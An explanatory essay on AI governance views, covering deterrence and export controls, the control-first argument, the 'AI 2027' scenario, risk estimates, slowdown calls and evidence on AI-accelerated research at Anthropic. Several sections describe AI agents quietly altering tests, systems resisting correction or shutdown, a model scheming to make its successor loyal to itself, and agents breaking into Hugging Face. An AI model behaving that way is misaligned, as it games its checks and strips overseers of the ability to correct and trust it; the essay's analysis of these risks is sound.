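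Red lines are harder still because AI takes over research gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a distinct event. If a model does 60% of a laboratory's research this year and 70% next year, a rival has no obvious moment to act. The rival could start a conflict over an ordinary commercial project if it acted too early, and would achieve nothing if it acted too late.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that deterrence would slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Hendrycks and colleagues can accept this, since they see the standoff as temporary and hope states will use the time to agree on inspections. The paper also warns of military escalation, especially if developers learn to resist hacking and missiles become the only credible threat. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that states should explain in advance how they would escalate, put data centres far from cities and agree not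 to fortify them. These precautions are sensible, but they require the kind of negotiated restraint that MAIM was meant to do without. Hendrycks and colleagues also say that MAIM already describes relations between the AI powers, but a president's announcement at the UN that he intended to win suggests that it is not working well.

### Chips, model weights and terrorists

Export controls are the most developed of this view's priorities. Hendrycks and colleagues want sellers of advanced chips to obtain licences that identify the buyer and any planned transfer, and they want inspectors to check that the chips have not been moved. A chip could also estimate its position from signal delays, to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, and shut down in the wrong country. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly want to keep chips from terrorists and small hostile states, although the same controls can hold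 back a major rival.

The case for export controls rests on the close link between compute and capability, but abilities that once needed a huge model can later run on a phone, so controls do little more than delay rivals. They can also encourage a rival to make its own chips, as Global Times' *Rise of new form of 'digital colonialism' in AI era* argues. Global Times is Chinese state media and has an interest in making this argument, but the incentive is real. Trump has also loosened controls on US partners by repealing a framework that had restricted AI exports to countries such as India, and his administration now promotes packages of American AI abroad.

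Securing a model's parameters, or weights, matters because a thief who copies them avoids the whole cost of training. Developers would have to guard against disloyal employees as well as hackers, without making research impossibly slow. Good security also complicates MAIM, because it shuts out the foreign spies who are supposed to reassure their governments.

The clearest common interest among rival states is keeping dangerous tools from terrorists. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, with limited expertise, released sarin gas in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. An engineered disease could spread to every country. Companies that make DNA to order can refuse requests for known pathogens, and AI developers can block similar requests to their models. Amodei has proposed an international ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Open-weight models would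 be the hardest part of such a ban. China promotes them as a shared resource, and WAM reports more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese models, so Beijing would have to hold back any future ones that proved dangerous.

Crisis communication requires much less of either side. If a training run collapses or an AI agent attacks a power grid, a government needs to know quickly whether a rival did it on purpose. Neither country has to give up its lead to set up a hotline, which helps explain why Trump agreed to one with Xi while refusing almost everything else.

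## The view that keeping control of AI comes first

A hotline helps only while the governments using it can still stop the AI system that caused the emergency. People who put control first fear that governments could lose that ability within a few years. They think loss of control outweighs every other stake because neither national advantage nor wider access is worth much if nobody can correct the systems.

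Paul Christiano is the view's most prominent recent advocate. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique that made modern chatbots possible, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano 2026), a set of lectures he gave in Toronto in November, he says there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. In the takeover he describes, AI systems would decide what happens on Earth, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

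The argument has four premises, all of which critics dispute: AI will outperform people at most tasks, its training can give it aims that nobody intended, a capable system with such aims has reason to resist correction, and a failure to control it could be permanent.

### AI that outperforms people

Christiano sees no evidence that progress will slow in the next four years, according to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026). If those years resemble the period since 2018, he expects billions of AI systems that outperform the best people at everything and think far faster. He also cites a test of freelance projects that take a person about ten hours. AI completed fewer than 2% of them acceptably a year ago and now completes around 40%, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026).

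Trends can end, though, and the models METR tested in November still had poor judgement. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that beat people at every task was 2047. But that survey was done in 2023, and its median was 13 years earlier than the previous year's. A takeover also wouldn't require AI to be better at everything, since skill at hacking, persuasion and weapons design might be enough.

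Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that capable AI systems gain no power as long as people refuse to give it to them. Christiano replies that refusing is also risky when other companies and countries are using the systems. For example, a bank that requires human approval for every payment may lose customers to one that doesn't.

### Scores and aims

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A coding agent told to make a program pass its tests can fix the program or quietly alter the tests. If both earn full marks, training reinforces whichever the agent did. Developers can penalise altering the tests, but training will still reward any cheating the grader misses. Christiano says that penalties sometimes teach models to cheat more cleverly.

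Critics can object that a score may shape a model without becoming its goal. Evolution favoured people who had many children, yet people use contraception. A model trained on scores might likewise end up with a set of habits, most of them helpful, as today's chatbots largely have. This is a good objection to the idea that AI must seek reward, but the premise requires only that a system's aims differ from those its developers intended, much as the use of contraception departs from what evolution favoured.

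The gap also becomes harder to notice as the work becomes harder to check. In BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, Christiano predicts that human feedback will probably stop working as a training method at some point, and that people will need AI to review other AI. His organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative, but he puts the chance that it will succeed closer to 10% than 50%.

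### Reasons to resist correction

A system doesn't have to value its own survival to resist a shutdown. Whatever its aim, it will usually achieve less of it if its operators switch it off or retrain it. Let V be how fully it achieves its aim if it escapes correction, C how fully if it accepts correction, and F how fully if it resists and fails. A system that cares only about this aim does better by resisting when its chance of success, s, is high enough:

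s > (C − F)/(V − F)

If, for illustration, V is 10, C is 4 and F is 0, the threshold is 40%. A weak system with little chance of winning would accept correction and look safe. A stronger system with the same aims might resist, so good behaviour today is imperfect evidence of how more capable models will behave.

Amodei objects that pessimists assume an AI would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. A system with many modest aims, including respect for its operators' decisions, would lose little by accepting correction, so C would be close to V and the threshold close to 100%. A contributor to *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replies that pessimists argue carefully for single-mindedness rather than assuming it.

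Events have weakened Amodei's objection somewhat. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself describes the agents that broke into Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective". But the incident supports only part of the premise. According to the introduction to Christiano's lectures, the agents did not treat people as obstacles and had no ambition to take over completely. Christiano expects future systems to take that further step. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, he thinks a system that learns to hide its cheating could come to see the people who restrict it as obstacles to its goal.

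### Failures that people cannot undo

After most accidents, people can investigate and try again. They might not be able to after losing control of an AI system that could copy itself to new computers, obtain computing power and adapt to attempts to shut it down. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a RAND study of extreme countermeasures, such as shutting down the global internet or disabling electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic pulses. Even these might not work, partly because some data centres have shielding.

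Optimists reply that smaller accidents would come first and teach people what to fix. Well-behaved AI could also help, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, expects it to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. Both would lower the risk, but a warning is useful only if somebody acts on it. A system that could judge its chances of success would also wait until they were good, so the early accidents would come mainly from systems that judged badly.

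Other dangers besides loss of control could do permanent harm. An engineered pandemic could kill most people, and a dictator with automated police might never lose power. Advocates of this view can reply that even a dictatorship has human rulers, who age, quarrel and sometimes change their minds. That is a reason to rank loss of control higher if the dangers are about equally likely, but it isn't evidence that they are.

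### What happens in "AI 2027"

The most concrete account of a takeover is "AI 2027", which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company whose models help build their successors. Early in 2027, China steals the weights of its Agent-2 model. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of Agent-3, which programs better than any person. In September, Agent-4 surpasses the best human AI researchers, and its copies make about a year's progress every week.

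Training has rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at research and appearing honest, but has not made it share OpenBrain's aims. When OpenBrain has Agent-4 design the next model, Agent-4 plans to make that model loyal to Agent-4. Researchers find worrying signs but no proof, and someone leaks their warning to the press. A committee of executives and officials must then decide whether to keep using Agent-4, with China close behind.

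In one of the story's two endings, the committee makes only superficial fixes. Agent-5 wins the trust of the government and the armed forces, reaches a sham peace with its Chinese counterpart and, in 2030, kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the committee withdraws Agent-4 and builds models whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a handful of people control superintelligence.

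The scenario makes a takeover easier to understand, because the people in it have ordinary motives and the disaster doesn't depend on a machine suddenly turning evil. Its detail also makes it seem more likely than it is, since the theft, the leak and the vote all have to happen. "AI 2027" treated 2027 as the most likely year, with median estimates somewhat later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo said "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty, and that winter the team's revised model put automated coding several years later than before. In the spring of 2026 the team brought its forecasts forward again. These revisions bear more on how much time governments have than on whether the sequence is possible.

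### What the probabilities mean

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at above 10%, according to StartupCafe's *Elon Musk cere ca OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta şi marile companii chineze*. He considers current models low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, and other scientists warned in *Science* in 2024 that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI. Bengio told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025 that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

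The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is the most pessimistic. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that everyone would die if anyone built a superintelligence with methods like today's. Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*.

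| Who | Event | Condition or period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within one year | 4% |
| Christiano, September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | Within three years | 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | If developers take the fastest route | About 50% |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | Within a decade | Above 10% |
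| Amodei, before September 2026 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | If anyone builds superintelligence with current methods | Near certainty |

The figures describe different events, so averaging them would be meaningless. Even one person's estimates can vary widely with the definition. In 2023, Christiano gave a 22% chance of an AI takeover but a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

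These numbers are degrees of belief, not observed frequencies. A weather forecaster who often says "10%" can count how many of those days were wet, but nobody can check a forecaster's record on AI takeovers. Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about the risk. The structure of the argument helps explain this. Someone who gives each of the four premises a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, ends up with a 66% risk, while someone who gives each 50% ends up with 6%.

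The motives of those who warn about AI also complicate the debate. According to Infobae, Gizmodo observed that some safety organisations raise money and that urgency helps them do so, but considered it cynical to look only at that motive. Developers may also like to advertise how powerful their products are.

The estimates are still evidence that well-informed people, some of whom would profit from rapid progress, consider disaster a realistic possibility. Christiano's 50% estimate is more useful to a government than an unconditional one because it depends on whether developers choose the fastest route. He expects they won't, so he thinks the real probability is much lower, but still "exceptionally high" with realistic policies.

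### The calls to slow down

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to Semafor's *Anthropic calls for AI development slowdown to ensure safety*. In July, more than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a statement warning about systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand. According to Fortune (2026), they wanted Washington to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing development. They did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

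Amodei went further in his September essay, writing that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, more capable agents, as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face break-in, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Slowing down made little sense to him in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

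Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each frontier company with access similar to an employee's, as supervisors do in some banks. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic to the first step straight away, but he wants to keep advanced chips from China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Withholding chips could make the third step harder.

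Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed in a post the same day and promised to admit evaluators too, according to NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026). The Business Times' *'Ill-advised moment'* (2026) reports that he told Fortune a 10% chance of killing everybody by the end of the decade was unacceptable, and that he ruled out selling OpenAI shares to the public in 2026. Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026) reports that OpenAI had discussed pausing as it reached new levels of capability, and that Altman hoped the rest of the industry and foreign governments would join in.

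Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right" but proposed instead that the main American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. In an earlier version, rivals would have had one or two weeks to inspect a model and report dangers to Washington and Beijing, according to Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Risks*. He doubted that research would slow but said companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding them would limit misuse, but it would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test.

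Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown, and the speaker of the House of Representatives, Mike Johnson, warned that emergency regulation would let China win the AI race, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, told the companies to slow down if their models frightened them and to stop pretending they needed permission. Sacks is right that any company can delay its own model, but a company that slows alone may lose customers and staff to a rival, which may then build the dangerous model itself. He also suspected the leading companies of wanting rules that would hold back newer competitors, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used for AI, has called the risks overblown.

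Some critics want more control over AI but distrust the people asking for it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race invites the worst outcomes, but he does not want the industry to police itself and points out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, is winning the race. According to Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Global Times in China called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.

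### From independent testing to a halt

Independent testing is the mildest priority that follows from this view. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that in June Amodei called for outside experts to test frontier models for loss of control and three other dangers, including automated research. A government agency could block models that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Embedded evaluators would go further, because they could also examine how a company trains a model. By November Anthropic had begun working with some such evaluators, and Amodei wrote that a White House accord on superintelligence had recommended similar steps to the whole industry.

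In his November essay, Amodei proposes legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes developers can make it safe. Anyone who doubts that developers can make it safe will find the plan too weak, since testing can reveal a dangerous aim without showing anyone how to remove it.

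MIRI wants governments to be able to halt AI development. Barnett, who works there, sets out a plan in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of compute and gather all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres. They would also restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. People could keep using existing models. A country can require testing on its own initiative, but it would be unlikely to accept a long halt unless it could check that its rivals had stopped too.

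### Barnett's closing window

Barnett's August 2026 paper also addresses governments that don't want a halt now. He argues that they might want one later, but by then have lost the ability to impose it. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Stopping a dangerous training run therefore means watching a few huge sites, whereas stopping people from using the finished model could mean watching almost every small cluster in the world. Deleting the model would not reassure a rival, because nobody can prove that no copies remain.

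Better training methods make monitoring AI training harder each year. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that now takes 100,000 chips would need only 100 of the same chips after a little over six years at the slowest rate, or less than two years at the fastest. Monitors would then have to find training runs small enough to fit in an ordinary building.

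He lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the option and rates five of them almost impossible to reverse. These include continued improvements in training methods and the creation of a dangerous model, even if its developer never releases it. Most of the four he rates reversible are political, such as company lobbying or a refusal to accept foreign inspectors. The ratings are his judgements, but the pattern is plausible, because a government can change its policy on inspections more easily than it can erase researchers' knowledge of a better algorithm.

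Barnett recommends five measures:

- tracking AI chips, as Hendrycks and colleagues also propose, and selling fewer directly to small buyers, who could rent computing power instead;
- keeping chip production in few hands through export controls on manufacturing equipment;
- developing ways to tell whether chips are training a model or running one;
- requiring developers to report capabilities and incidents, and protecting whistleblowers;
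- starting to exchange information between the United States and China.

Barnett says these measures would cost relatively little today. That may be true for the countries that own most of the chips, but steering small buyers towards rented computing power would leave poorer countries dependent on foreign suppliers who could cut them off. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to relying on a single chokepoint applies here too. Barnett admits that nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, so his argument would seem just as urgent if he made it five years too early, which makes it a better case for cheap preparations than for a halt.

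### The cost of waiting

Slowing down has victims too. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. About 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a share f of those deaths, a delay of T years saves more lives than it costs when it cuts the risk of everyone dying by more than

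0.75% × f × T

Suppose AI would prevent half of all deaths, which is very optimistic. The two years Amodei hopes for would be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points, less than a tenth of Hubinger's minimum estimate. A halt of twenty years would have to reduce it by more than 7.5 points.

This calculation leaves out the poverty and illness that AI might relieve, and the future generations who would never exist if humanity went extinct. It probably overstates the harm of a short delay, because hospitals and firms don't yet make full use of the models they already have. It also assumes that a delay reduces the risk. If careful developers slowed down while a careless one caught up, they could give up the benefits and increase the danger.

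## Will AI speed up its own development?

How long governments have to prepare for advanced AI, or to agree on a slowdown, depends on how quickly AI improves. If the current trajectory continues, people will still set the pace of AI research, so governments can expect several more years of progress at roughly the recent rate. In a take-off, AI does the research, and each improvement helps it find the next one sooner. Several years' worth of progress could then happen in one year, and an agreement that took three years to negotiate would come too late.

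AI that works on AI research will not necessarily cause a take-off, because researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first and each later one takes more effort. Progress accelerates only if better AI adds research effort faster than the remaining problems get harder.

### The basic model

Forecasters express this balance as r, the number of times software capability doubles for each doubling of cumulative research. Software capability is how much useful AI work a developer can get from a fixed set of chips. Cumulative research is all the work that people and machines have put into AI software so far. To double software capability once, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r).

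Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. Each doubling of software capability needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the improved AI also does twice as much research per month, so the time per doubling changes by a factor of

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

At r = 1.5, each doubling takes about 79% as long as the one before, so progress accelerates. At r = 0.7, each takes about 135% as long, and progress slows even though AI does all the work. At r = 1 the pace is constant.

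The table shows how long ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took six months. Six months is close to the recent pace. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) cites estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves three- to sixfold a year, so reaching the same performance a year later takes a third to a sixth as much compute. At that rate, efficiency doubles every five to eight months.

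| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | Nearly 27 years |
| 1.0 | 100% | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 89% | Just over 3 years |
| 1.5 | 79% | About 2 years and 2 months |

Small differences in r therefore have large consequences. The OECD's Progress Slows and Progress Accelerates scenarios correspond to r values of about 0.7 and 1.2, although the OECD counts doublings of task length instead of software capability.

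At r = 1.5, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 29 months, but real processes run into limits long before that. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, expect growth to follow an S-shaped curve that eventually flattens, but nobody knows how capable AI would be by then.

### Estimates of r

To estimate r, researchers divide the number of times efficiency doubled over some period by the number of times cumulative research doubled. If efficiency triples in a year, which is about 1.6 doublings, and cumulative research doubles, r is about 1.6. If cumulative research quadruples instead, r is about 0.8. The estimate depends heavily on how they measure research, since a developer's staff and its computing power for experiments can grow at very different rates.

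Eth and Davidson (2025) reviewed the evidence in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* and concluded that feedback from better AI could outweigh the growing difficulty of discoveries. Later that year, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, Davidson and Houlden used a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the balance between these two effects. At the bottom of that range, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and at the top, about 61% as long. They estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

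The range for r is so wide that the median alone is not very informative. If r were equally likely to fall anywhere in that range on a logarithmic scale, the chance of it being above 1 would be about 58%. The historical data also come from research by people, and r could fall as software approaches the best performance possible on a given set of chips.

### Limits from chips, experiments and people

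AI can propose thousands of ideas in an hour, but a developer still needs chips to test them. If AI labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, and the number of chips is fixed, doubling the labour makes research only about 1.4 times as fast. Each doubling would then take 2^(1/r − 1/2) times as long as the last. At r = 1.5, that is 12% longer, so progress would slow down rather than accelerate as it does in the basic model. Progress would accelerate only if r were above 2.

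Better algorithms could relieve this shortage by reducing the compute each experiment needs. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, so researchers also need to run compute-intensive tests near full size. Whitfill and Wu (2025) examined this problem in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four developers from 2014 to 2024. Extra labour could make up for scarce compute in one version of their model, but not in another that allowed for the growing size of frontier models.

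Experiments also take time. At r = 1.5, the fourth doubling in the table takes three months. If a new model took three months to train, acceleration would stall at that point unless developers shortened their training runs or improved models without retraining them from scratch.

People could be another bottleneck. If AI did 80% of the work instantly but people did the other 20% at their old speed, research would be at most five times as fast. To speed it up further, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks, which may be the ones it does worst.

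### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether this feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and staff numbers. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

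METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main measurement is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

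METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the causes simply add together, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 times its old pace without AI, and AI raised that pace by about two-thirds. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It is much less sure about the role of other factors, which probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

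AI progress has sped up before without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its own capability index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models arrived. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models. One successful technique can therefore speed up progress considerably. However, METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so the slower rate against which it measured Anthropic already includes the reasoning-model boom.

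A doubled pace also doesn't prove that r is above 1. A tool can double researchers' speed once and then bring no further gains. Self-sustaining acceleration requires each improvement in AI to speed up the next, which one year of data cannot establish. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its assessment several times as more information came in. AI was mostly assisting human researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, although Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that it might soon.

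In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz says a simple extrapolation could put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. This extrapolation assumes the hardest research tasks will be as easy to automate as the ones AI already does. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that the acceleration might be limited to tasks a computer can grade. If so, models could keep getting better at writing and testing code while still choosing poor research questions, as they did when METR asked them to design evaluations.

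Outsiders cannot check METR's conclusion properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged this drawback but said publishing the details could show rivals how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. The estimate is therefore credible as the judgement of people with unusual access, but it covers only one company and has a wide margin of error.

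### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which applies if the company observes or expects a large enough speed-up. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the central estimate in a private version of the report was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's leading indicators.

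METR examined both versions in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR also said the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

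On 10 November, in an amended filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast, and it doesn't show that Claude can develop its own successor. Anthropic has the best information for such a forecast, but it has an interest in convincing investors that its models will improve quickly.

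### AI's share of the code and research

In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions, according to an October filing reported by Infobae. But writing code is only part of AI research. Someone still has to decide which experiments to run and interpret the results.

The amount of code is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimates from this that coding agents have at least doubled a researcher's total output. His calculation assumes that each line is as useful and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. A commenter on Kwa's post notes that if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, and every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, the researcher could produce at most twice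 as much code, however fast coding became. An eightfold rise means that the amount of other work per piece of code can vary, or that researchers are now writing code they would once have considered not worth the time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index meant to measure directly how much AI research AI itself performs. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and Claude "leads" a task if it can complete most of it from a brief instruction, under human oversight. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%. No area had reached full autonomy.

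The 26% figure is a share of tasks, so it doesn't measure how much AI contributed to progress. AI could lead a quarter of the work and still contribute little to the best ideas if most of the important decisions were in the other 74%. Anthropic also relied on its own models to rate the work, and there is no shared method for comparing developers. If the models rated the work consistently, the rise over six months is more informative than the level.

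Employees' estimates of their own productivity are the least reliable evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive on average. That was double what staff had reported with an earlier model a few months before. Yet METR estimated that the company's progress had only doubled over the year.

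The gap exists partly because people use AI for tasks they would not otherwise have done. METR (2026) therefore asked about the speed and value of work separately in a survey of AI users. Staff may also overestimate their gains. METR criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size, lack of detail and framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar concerns about what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

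### Better algorithms or more compute?

AI systems that do research could speed up AI development without waiting for more chips if better algorithms also improve AI. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives evidence that they do. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which is less than outsiders had typically guessed.

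He also compares benchmark scores with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training teaches it to solve problems and use tools. A lower loss is better. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904, but o1 scored 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index and GPT-4o only 127. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, yet scored 137. The main difference was reinforcement learning, which greatly improved o1 without changing its pretraining loss.

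Reinforcement learning also uses compute, so this comparison does not separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, before AI did much AI research, so their improvement is not evidence about whether AI can find new methods. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on LessWrong, one user writes that Anthropic has confirmed that the figure of 10^26 includes reinforcement learning, but another points out that it covers only "most" models, so the strongest may have used more. Training totals also leave out the many experiments that produced the methods. Kaplan's account makes rapid progress without much larger training runs more plausible, which complicates limits based on compute. But it does not show that progress could continue without a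 large supply of chips for experiments.

### When experts expect human-level AI

Experts are uncertain about when machines will outperform people at every task. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The combined forecast gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

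Researchers were also asked when machines would be able to take over every occupation. The 10% date was 2037 and the median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. The two answers are hard to reconcile, because machines that could do every task could also do every job. Sarma and colleagues note that framing can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The survey also predates reasoning models and coding agents, so it is a poor guide to what researchers would say now.

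Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on growth in compute give central estimates in the 2030s for the arrival of general AI. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast events, the expected wait for general AI shrank from 50 years in earlier forecasts to five in 2025, even for definitions that included robotics. But these forecasters choose to take part, and many read the same news and arguments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

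Short-range forecasts have also been wrong. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and METR's team did not expect substantial acceleration either, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. The projection comes from one company's internal index, but governments can soon check it. Once AI substantially automates more than half of AI research, Sarma and colleagues recommend rethinking any plan that assumes slow progress. If "leading" a task counts as substantial automation, and the share of research that Claude leads keeps rising at its average rate between February and August, Anthropic would pass that mark early in 2027.

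## How fast could AI change growth and jobs?

Even if AI takes over most AI research, its effect on the economy depends on how much of everyone else's work it can do. Forecasts of that effect differ enormously. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) collects estimates in which AI adds anything from 0.1 to 30 percentage points a year to growth over the next decade. At a growth rate of g, output doubles in

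ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + g) years

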